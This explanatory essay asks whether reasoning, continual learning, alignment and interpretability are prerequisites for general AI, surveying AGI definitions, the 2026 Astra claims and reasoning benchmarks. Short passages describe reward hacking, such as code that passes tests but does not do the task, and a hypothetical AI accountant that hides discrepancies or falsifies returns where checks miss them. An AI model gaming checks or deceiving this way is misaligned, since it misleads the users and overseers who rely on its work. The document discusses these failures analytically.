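# Must reasoning, continual learning, alignment and interpretability be solved before AI becomes generally capable?

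## What would it mean for a problem to be a prerequisite for general AI?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that is competent at roughly the full range of human cognitive work, rather than at a single task such as chess. Researchers disagree about how near it is, and much of the disagreement concerns four unsolved problems: reasoning, continual learning, alignment and interpretability. Some think no system can be general until someone solves them. Others expect developers to build a general system anyway, through steady improvement or by working around the problems. A third group thinks developers could build one without solving these problems, but should not. People use the word "prerequisite" for all of these positions, so they often misunderstand one another.

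### How developers build a language model

Most of today's candidates for general capability are large language models, with software that lets them use tools. A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is gibberish.

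In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes an enormous body of text and predicts the next word at each point. A training program compares each prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely. Predicting well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

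A pretrained model continues text and has no particular tendency to be correct or useful. Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers give it that tendency. The model attempts many tasks, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as a program that tests the model's code. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The model learns whatever scores well, which is not always what the grader's designers intended.

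Developers then normally freeze the weights and release the model. A user's correction will influence the rest of that conversation, because the model reads it as part of its input. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts from the same weights as before.

### The four problems

Reasoning is the ability to get from known facts to a conclusion that follows from them, often over many steps and on problems unlike those in training. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles. Sceptics suspect that models recall patterns that merely resemble reasoning, while their opponents question whether this matters if the answers are right.

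Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills from a stream of experience without losing earlier abilities. People do this in every new job, but a model with fixed weights can do it only by storing what it learns outside those weights, if at all.

Alignment is the problem of making a system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody can check. A well-known failure is reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't do what the task requires. Burnell and colleagues classify alignment under "propensities", meaning what a system tends to do, which they separate from what it can do.

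Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. Developers can record every calculation in a network and still not know why it gave one answer rather than another, because the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent.

### Four meanings of "must"

Someone who says that one of these problems must be solved before general AI may mean that, by definition, a system without the ability would not count as general, whatever else it could do. They may instead be making an engineering claim, that nobody can build a generally capable system until the problem is solved. They may be making a claim about use, that the system could exist but no firm or hospital would use it. Or they may be making a safety claim, that people could build and use the system but would be wrong to. Testing each claim requires different evidence. For example, a generally capable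 system built with the problem unsolved would refute the engineering claim but not the safety claim.

Suppose a company sells small businesses an AI accountant that keeps the books, reconciles them with the bank and files the tax return. Reasoning is an engineering prerequisite, because a system that cannot work out why two ledgers differ by £412 cannot do the job, and no change in the law or in customers' attitudes would help. Interpretability is not an engineering prerequisite, because the system can keep accurate accounts even if nobody can explain its network. But if the tax authority refused any return unless the preparer could trace how each judgement arose inside the system, the company could not sell the accountant even though it worked. Interpretability would then be a condition of use, which a legislature could remove without any advance in interpretability.

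Whether an AI accountant needs continual learning depends largely on what the buyer means by "accountant". A junior accountant at a bakery learns over some months that the owner pays one supplier in cash and tends to record the van twice. If being an accountant includes learning such things on the job, continual learning is required by definition. But if it only means delivering correct accounts, a system that reads a written briefing on the bakery every morning qualifies.

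Alignment is harder to classify. An AI accountant might learn in training that reviewers like tidy books, and so hide small discrepancies wherever a check is unlikely. The company still has a product that pleases its clients, so alignment looks like only a safety prerequisite. But if the system comes to invent a figure on every page, it no longer does an accountant's job, and the same problem prevents the company from building the product it intended. An argument about mild misalignment therefore does not carry over to severe misalignment.

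Real statements are usually harder to classify. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman, whose company makes ChatGPT, describes safety, security and alignment as "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". He could mean that badly aligned models don't work well enough to be worth building. He could also mean that OpenAI holds back working models because they fall short of its own standards. His talk of "requirements" and "standards" fits the second reading better, but only the first would make alignment an engineering prerequisite.

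### Solved, reduced or worked around

Whether a problem still stands in the way of general AI also depends on what counts as dealing with it. For example, engineers could deal with a model's arithmetic errors in three ways. They have solved the problem in principle once they know a method that removes the errors and understand why it works, even if the method is still too slow or expensive to sell. They have reduced it enough for practical purposes when the model makes fewer errors than a human bookkeeper, even if nobody can predict where the next one will occur. They have worked around it when the model passes every sum to a calculator program, which gives correct results even though the model itself is no better at arithmetic.

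How much a problem must be reduced depends on the purpose. Developers can reduce it enough to build and sell a product while leaving it far too large for safety. Most clients would accept one accidental error in ten thousand entries. But a system that files a million tax returns a year and deliberately falsifies one in ten thousand would commit a hundred frauds a year, and these may share a pattern that the auditors' software misses every time.

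Workarounds are more disputed, and memory is the current example. Brockman calls it a detail whether memory gets "baked into the weights" or sits in a scratchpad where the model writes things down. He cares whether the system can learn from its user and adapt, and he says that notes in a scratchpad have gone "unreasonably far". Hendrycks and colleagues take nearly the opposite view in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores AI systems against a well-educated adult. They call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which strength in one area compensates for profound weakness in another, and warn of "a brittle illusion of general capability". For that reason, they switch off external tools when they test long-term memory. *A Bad Definition of AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that quotes these passages, objects that even if some AGIs might pass such a test, it doesn't follow that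 all of them would. A system could become generally competent through the contortions that the test forbids.

The essay has the stronger argument on the engineering question. If a workaround delivers the results, then solving the underlying problem was not a prerequisite for those results. But whether a workaround is brittle is an empirical question, and a given one may well be. We can find out by making the workaround's task harder until it fails. For example, we could let the bakery's briefing grow to ten thousand pages, some of them outdated and some contradictory, and see whether the accounts stay right. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system with its built-in tools. They concede that this has an odd consequence, much like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

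### The answer moves with the definition

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) compared nine definitions of AGI in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, and the prerequisites differ from one to the next. Murray Shanahan's definition requires a system that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human", which makes learning part of the definition. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and does not specify how they do it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGIs, because they could handle an open-ended range of topics and tasks. If they were right, none of the four problems can have been an engineering prerequisite, since all four were unsolved at the time.

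Morris and colleagues replied that generality was not enough. They separated generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, from performance, which is how well it does them compared with people who have the relevant skill. Most definitions combine the two. A pocket calculator, to use Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The framework divides performance into five levels above "No AI", and both narrow and general systems can reach each level.

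| Level | Performance required | Narrow system placed at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue |
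| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

A general system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1, "Emerging AGI", along with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition of AGI. Shanahan's definition fits "Competent AGI", while OpenAI's threshold of replacing human labour is closer to "Virtuoso AGI", level 4. A problem that doesn't stop a system from reaching level 1 might well stop it from reaching level 4.

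The framework also addresses several of the four meanings of "must". It defines general AI by capabilities rather than processes, so a system need not think like a human and nobody need be able to explain how its network works, although a footnote allows that interpretability research may one day make it possible to measure processes. The definition covers what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so it excludes conditions of use. Physical skills are optional, but Morris and colleagues list the ability to learn new tasks among the "key prerequisites" for generality because, they argue, nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use. They do not require that learning change the weights, and by their rule about processes, a system that learned equally well from a notebook ought to count. Alignment appears only in a separate scale for autonomy, whose top level, a fully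 autonomous agent, presupposes that the system acts in an aligned way without continuous oversight.

Morris and colleagues offered no benchmark and declined to fix the share of tasks that a general system must master. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades rival ways of judging AGI claims, describes their framework as a structured space with no single threshold and no set procedure for revising its levels or benchmarks. The framework also divides breadth less finely than performance. According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for treating systems as simply narrow or general, and proposed five grades of breadth instead.

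Frameworks can also differ in which people they compare AI with. Burnell and colleagues, whose paper follows up the 2023 framework and shares some of its authors, divide cognition into ten faculties and propose to compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues would compare the AI accountant with people who can do accounts. That standard is much harder to meet than the median of Burnell's sample, because most adults who have finished secondary school have never done accounts.

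### The claims of September 2026

The lack of a threshold for general AI became a practical matter when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) that Brockman told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide. Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans, which is looser than the charter's wording about autonomy and economically valuable work. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

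Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without hedging that "AGI has arrived", but gave no definition. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had sold the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. This gives Huang a stake in the answer, though it doesn't make him wrong. It was also his second such announcement of the year, and his grounds had changed. The first had rested on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

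The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, then compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". The tests it lists require different abilities. Turing's imitation game requires conversation that passes as human. The Coffee Test requires a robot that can work in a stranger's kitchen, which would make robotics a prerequisite, although the DeepMind framework expressly does not require it. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

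Astra's record against this list is patchy, more because of missing tests than failures. It did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose makers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. For the imitation game, the Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and some other proposed dimensions of intelligence had no direct evaluation of Astra. One model's achievements also don't count as another's, since a laboratory could have one model that proves theorems and another that runs a kitchen robot without having a system that does both. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced the proof, which Astra then formalised and verified.

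## Which unsolved problems do researchers say stand in the way?

People who reject the AGI claims of September 2026 usually point to something that AI systems still can't do. Several researchers have listed these missing abilities, and their lists overlap a good deal. Other critics think the language-model approach itself is the problem. A third view is that such lists are misleading because most abilities develop from a single process.

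### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* gives the most detailed list. Hendrycks and colleagues took it from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by studying how people's results on different mental tests correlate. They chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10 points to reward breadth. A system with 100 points would match a well-educated adult and count as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

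| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out what a shopper knows about a sealed can | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
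| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |

Hendrycks and colleagues single out long-term memory storage as the critical deficit. In one test, the system must format a balance sheet to a standard its user explained earlier in the week, which a model with fixed weights and no outside notes cannot do.

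Some other gaps don't show in the totals. Neither model earned a point for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. One test question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. GPT-5 also scored zero for visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating a shape, and for inferring a card-sorting rule from feedback on each attempt.

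The score is a poor measure of distance to general AI. GPT-5 missed 43 points, including 10 for memory storage and 7 for speed. Hardly anyone thinks slow reactions are keeping today's systems from AGI, yet they lower the score nearly as much as being unable to remember anything. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. All ten abilities are prerequisites for AGI by definition, but a system weak in one of them might still be able to do most human work.

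*Continual Learning*, an essay responding to the paper, argues that nobody can know when AGI will arrive, given the zero scores for memory. Forecasters can extrapolate from past progress in vision or language, it says, but continual learning has no trend to extrapolate. That is a fair warning against confident dates. But GPT-4 also scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning and its successor scored seven two years later, so a zero is no better evidence that a problem will last than that it will soon be solved.

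### The problems that recur

Three other lists name research problems rather than test scores. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), a self-published monograph, lists seven problems that "precede AGI". The writer Yarrow Bouchard names six problems in fundamental research. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave his list in interviews during 2025.

All three include some form of lasting learning among the unsolved problems. Kriuk includes it because networks trained on one task after another tend to forget the earlier ones, and the known remedies only partly work. Bouchard objects that models learn during training and then learn nothing while in use, a separation that people don't have. Hassabis named long-term memory in January 2025 and continual learning later that year.

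They also agree that something is missing in planning or reasoning. In Bouchard's example, making a sandwich includes fetching the bread, which requires walking to the kitchen, which may require stepping over the cat and stopping if it jumps up. A planner has to manage all these levels at once. Kriuk worries about composition, the ability to combine familiar concepts into new structures, because it is hard to distinguish from memorised patterns. Hassabis sets the highest bar, a system that could invent a game as good as Go or arrive at relativity from what Einstein knew. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution would not meet it, since mathematicians had posed the question long before.

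Kriuk and Bouchard both say that AI needs far more experience to learn than people do. Bouchard cites AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II. It imitated 971,000 human games, roughly 18 years of continuous play, and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The comparison is a little unfair, since a human beginner already knows what a map and an army are. A pretrained language model has a similar head start and can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. Its need for data would still prevent general capability in fields where little data exists and nobody can generate more.

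Bouchard and Kriuk also list generalisation. Bouchard's example is MuZero, which learned 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th without further training. Kriuk says that systems degrade unpredictably outside their training data and cannot detect when this is happening, so their confidence stays high while they fail. Bouchard treats the resulting errors as a problem of reliability, which many jobs require. A system that is right 90% of the time makes an impressive demonstration, but somebody has to check all its work, and moving from 90% to 99.9% may be harder than reaching 90% was. Hassabis likewise asks for consistent performance across all cognitive tasks.

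The remaining problem on Bouchard's list is learning from video. A language model can assign a probability to each possible next word, but video has no natural unit like a word, and predicting it pixel by pixel involves too many possibilities to handle.

Kriuk's remaining items are inferring what a vague instruction means and adapting without human help. In his view, most of the seven are the same problem, which is that people have to do the adapting whenever circumstances change. Making a model bigger widens the range of tasks it covers but doesn't change its structure. He points out that a model with 70 billion weights doesn't turn into a decision tree when one would suit the problem better. That's true, but today's models can write and run a program that builds a decision tree, which gives the user the same result.

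None of this shows that the items are engineering prerequisites. Kriuk offers no experiments, and he begins every entry with what "a plausible AGI must" do, which is a claim about what should count as AGI. Bouchard's claim that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems is too strong. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for planning, although their test, a two-week trip with awkward flights, is more predictable than a real kitchen.

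Despite his list of missing pieces, Hassabis said in the January interview that AGI was three to five years away, so he must have expected researchers to find those pieces quickly. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a collection of remarks by researchers at the leading laboratories, quotes him as saying that half of his company's effort goes into scaling. It also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying "it's hard to know what we need."

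A fifth list comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society that asked 24 researchers to review the field. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, they found that current architectures struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack a structured memory of events. They also saw gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world.

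| Missing piece | *A Definition of AGI* | Kriuk | Hassabis | Bouchard | AAAI panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning or lasting memory | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reasoning or planning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Vision or the physical world | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Reliability, or knowing one's limits | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Generalising to unfamiliar situations | partly | yes | no | yes | no |
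| Learning from little data | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Alignment | no | partly | no | no | no |
| Interpretability | no | no | no | no | no |

Alignment appears only once among these problems, as Kriuk's problem of inferring goals, which is mostly about understanding what people want. An AI accountant could know that the bakery's owner wants to hear about discrepancies and still hide them. Hendrycks and his co-authors left alignment out of their definition of general capability, though they are concerned about safety. Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who have both warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. They presumably think someone could build a generally capable system without solving alignment.

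Interpretability doesn't appear at all. The closest finding comes from the survey that accompanied the AAAI review (AAAI, 2025), in which 72.5% of the respondents who answered its questions on reasoning said that a process must be able to provide explanations to count as reasoning. But a model can give a fluent explanation of its answer without anyone knowing whether it matches what happened inside the network.

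### Objections to language models as such

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in February 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs", or large language models (Fortune, 2025). His main reason is that text contains very little of what a child learns by watching and handling things. He wants systems that learn a "world model", an internal model of how the physical world behaves, and use it to predict the results of their actions.

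AAAI argues this more fully in its chapter on robots and other physical systems. Writers leave out what every reader already knows, such as how a full cup behaves when it tips, so text lacks the common sense needed for acting in the world. Watching video doesn't fill the gap, because a passive observer sees what happened but can't act to test what would have happened otherwise. AAAI nevertheless allows that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect.

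However, the panel reported good work on adapting language models to produce plans for robots. It saw no intrinsic obstacle to machines that act in the world as well as people do, although nobody could yet build one that did so across a broad range of tasks. LeCun's claim was about "just" scaling, and no leading laboratory now does only that. Even if he is right, developers could still use language models as one part of a machine that acts competently in the world.

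Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has a more basic objection. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He finds it odd that the field needs the phrase "continual learning", because in his view all learning is continual. He and Javed argue from what they call the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent knows is therefore only an approximation and will be wrong somewhere. Since nobody can correct every error in advance, the agent must keep correcting itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument using the workplace.

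The hypothesis is hard to dispute, but it implies only that a general system must update itself, whether in its weights or in its notes. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in the answer, because their company, Oak Lab, is trying to build agents that learn from their own experience.

### How many researchers agree?

In a survey published in March 2025, AAAI asked its members how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The Decoder reports that 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About two-thirds of the survey's 475 respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research, while a fifth were students.

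The question was only about scaling up current approaches, and it covered all of them, not just language models. The figure therefore doesn't show that researchers think language models have hit a dead end, though people often cite it that way. A researcher who expected one more invention to produce AGI within three years could honestly have answered "very unlikely". Respondents could also skip topics, and slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots. If half of all respondents answered the AGI questions, the 76% would be about 180 people.

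The survey is also old for this field, since it came out before GPT-5. Nearly 62% of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. That view looks less plausible now, because in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work a neural model found the proof and formal verification came afterwards.

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked a panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026 when AGI would arrive, rather than which methods would produce it. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the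 panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expected year was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of 2039 or earlier. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave 2047. These dates could reflect doubts about scaling, or a belief that current methods will suffice but will take decades to meet the cost limit.

### One process or many?

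*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the dispute over scaling arguably the central one in AGI forecasting. It divides the dispute into two questions, whether larger models will keep improving and whether those improvements lead to general intelligence. People who doubt that itemised lists of unsolved problems are useful tend to answer yes to both.

Their case starts with how much a model has to learn to predict text. In the talk *Intuitions on Language Models*, Wei (2024), then a researcher at OpenAI, describes next-word prediction as "extreme multi-task learning". In a sentence that begins "Biden married Neilia Hunter, a student", predicting "Hunter" requires a fact about the world, predicting the comma requires knowledge of punctuation, and predicting "a" requires grammar, while "student" may be impossible to guess. Training on an enormous body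 of text includes millions of such tasks, without anyone having to list them. Larger models trained on more data make smaller errors on these tasks as a whole.

The OpenAI team behind GPT-4.5 described pretraining as compression, according to an account by Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine learning tools. A model can predict text it has never seen only if it has found regularities that describe the data briefly, and those regularities should also help with other tasks. The team therefore trusted pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error, more than scores on particular tasks. On this view, working through a list of missing abilities one by one doesn't address their underlying cause.

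The scores in *A Definition of AGI* give this view some support. Seven of the ten abilities improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including several that critics had called fundamental obstacles. But besides improving text prediction, OpenAI had added reinforcement learning for reasoning and the ability to handle sound and images. *AGI, ASI, A*I* makes a similar point about reasoning models and tool use, which arrived after some people had begun to say that GPT-4's approach needed something more. Loss is also an imprecise guide to useful abilities. Nobody can say what loss would correspond to original research in neuroscience, and some abilities don't appear until loss falls below a certain level.

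*Position* (2026) argues that returns from enlarging a single model are diminishing, and that systems of cooperating agents offer a better route. In *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Bakshi, an Indian lawyer, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to identify 23 constraints on general intelligence, such as the need for a system's symbols to connect with things in the world. He argues that none of these can be reduced to another, so no single advance, including further scaling, can produce AGI.

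The conclusion doesn't follow, because two abilities can differ in kind and still have a common cause. A child's height and vocabulary can't be reduced to one another, yet both increase as the child grows up. The number 23 also means little by itself, because Bakshi started with thirty candidates and merged some of them, and Kriuk admits that lists of capabilities are never complete. The count of remaining obstacles depends partly on how finely an author divides them, which matters a great deal to anyone who multiplies the odds of overcoming each one.

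Some people expect AI to find whatever is missing, so developers would need only a system good enough at research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the sceptical view that current architectures may be unable to invent the ones that would lead to AGI. Bouchard agrees, and dismisses the idea of AGI inventing itself as a kind of supernatural thinking. But human researchers could use a system's partial results even if the system couldn't complete the work alone, so sceptics have to show that such help would make no difference.

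The single-process view helps least with memory. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage, and a lower pretraining loss would not have raised the score, because the weights stay fixed after release however well the model predicts. To raise it, developers have to let the weights change or give the model somewhere else to store what it learns.

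## Did AI have to solve reasoning before it could do hard intellectual work?

Reasoning is the only one of the four problems where a claimed barrier has been seriously tested. In 2024 and 2025, researchers published careful experiments suggesting that language models only imitated reasoning. By the end of 2026, a model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Either the models learned to reason in the meantime, or hard intellectual work requires less than what the critics meant by "reasoning".

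### How a reasoning model learns

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each. If it has to answer a long problem immediately, it can do only as much calculation as the few tokens of the answer allow. The first remedy was to have the model write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the text works like scratch paper. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) explains that the networks behind language models can't solve some kinds of problem unaided, and that using the written steps as extra memory partly overcomes this limit. At first, users got models to write these steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt and adding "Let's think step by step".

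Developers then wanted models that did this well without prompting. Good worked solutions written by people for a model to copy are scarce and expensive, as Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues note in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Reinforcement learning on checkable answers avoids most of that cost. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24. The model writes eight attempts, each with its own steps, and three reach the correct answer, 408. A program checks the final answers and rewards those three attempts, which makes the model more likely to produce similar token sequences.

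Nobody needs to grade the steps. Over many problems, the model learns to do more of whatever tends to come before a right answer, including trying a second approach or rechecking a calculation. An attempt that reaches 408 through two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as a sound one, but errors rarely cancel, so sound methods earn the reward more often. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, showed that a model trained this way could match OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model.

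The third ingredient is more computation per question. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and developers usually let the user choose how much reasoning it does.

Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training teaches models anything new. One test is to give an ordinary model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Shojaee and colleagues found that ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models when both had the same total number of tokens. That suggests the ordinary models could already find the answers and training only made them do so more often. The reasoning models did better on two American school competition exams, from 2024 and 2025, but that result is hard to interpret. Human contestants found the 2025 exam easier than the 2024 one, but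 the models did worse on it, perhaps because questions from the 2024 exam were in their training data.

"Only more often" is a large concession on whether reasoning had to be solved first. Most of the skill is getting the answer right on the first attempt, or knowing which attempt to trust, so a bookkeeper whose hundred guesses include the right figure is no use.

### Schoolroom sums with the numbers changed

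The best-known evidence against the models' ability to reason began with GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only the four operations of arithmetic. By 2024 the strongest models got about 95% of them right. But the problems had been public since 2021, so they might have been in the models' training data.

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of the questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on them. Anyone who understands a problem should do equally well when its numbers change, but 21 of the models scored higher on the originals than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

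GSM-Symbolic also made the problems longer. One template asks for the cost of a 60-minute call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, which comes to $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the answer to $24. The hardest version adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings it to $18. A separate test added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

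| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data, not doing true logical reasoning. Their results support this conclusion much better for small models than for large ones. When each problem had two more clauses, Phi-3-mini lost more than half its score, GPT-4o lost seven points, and o1-preview scored slightly higher than on the shorter problems.

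The evidence from changing names and numbers in the questions is also weaker than it looks. A model with a 79% chance of getting each question right will score anywhere from about 71 to 87 on a set of 100 by chance, and the variation that Mirzadeh and colleagues found for Gemma2-9b is no wider than that. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made a similar statistical objection. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drop from the original questions is not significant on Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who has truly understood a question gets it right every time, so there should be no luck to allow for. That is a reasonable ideal, but schoolchildren who understand a question can still get it wrong when they are tired.

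Chance can't explain GPT-4o's 32-point drop in the last column. Some of the questions could mislead a person. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a pupil might well assume that the donation matters, because school problems seldom include useless facts. But o1-preview also failed a clearer question, which gave the prices of some school supplies, mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year and asked what Liam should pay now. The model used last year's prices. So the models of 2024 did have trouble identifying which facts matter. The early reasoning models had the least trouble, although o1-preview may have differed from GPT-4o in more than its training in reasoning.

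### Discs, boats and the limits of typing

In June 2025 Shojaee and colleagues, another Apple team that shared several members with the first, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 moves and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and restacking blocks. The team ran 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and checked every move with a simulator.

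"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, which differed by model and puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to almost zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had most of their token limit left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help, even though following a method should be far easier than devising one.

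Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he wrote largely with the model Claude Opus, argued that the test was at fault. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough to write out the solution for 12 discs but not 13. A model that gets 99.99% of its tokens right would still have only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 of them without an error, and a single error fails the whole answer. Some models had stopped deliberately, and one wrote that it was doing so "to avoid making this too long". River Crossing also has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds only three people, so the test had counted unsolvable puzzles as failures by the models. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the 15-disc puzzle, they nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens.

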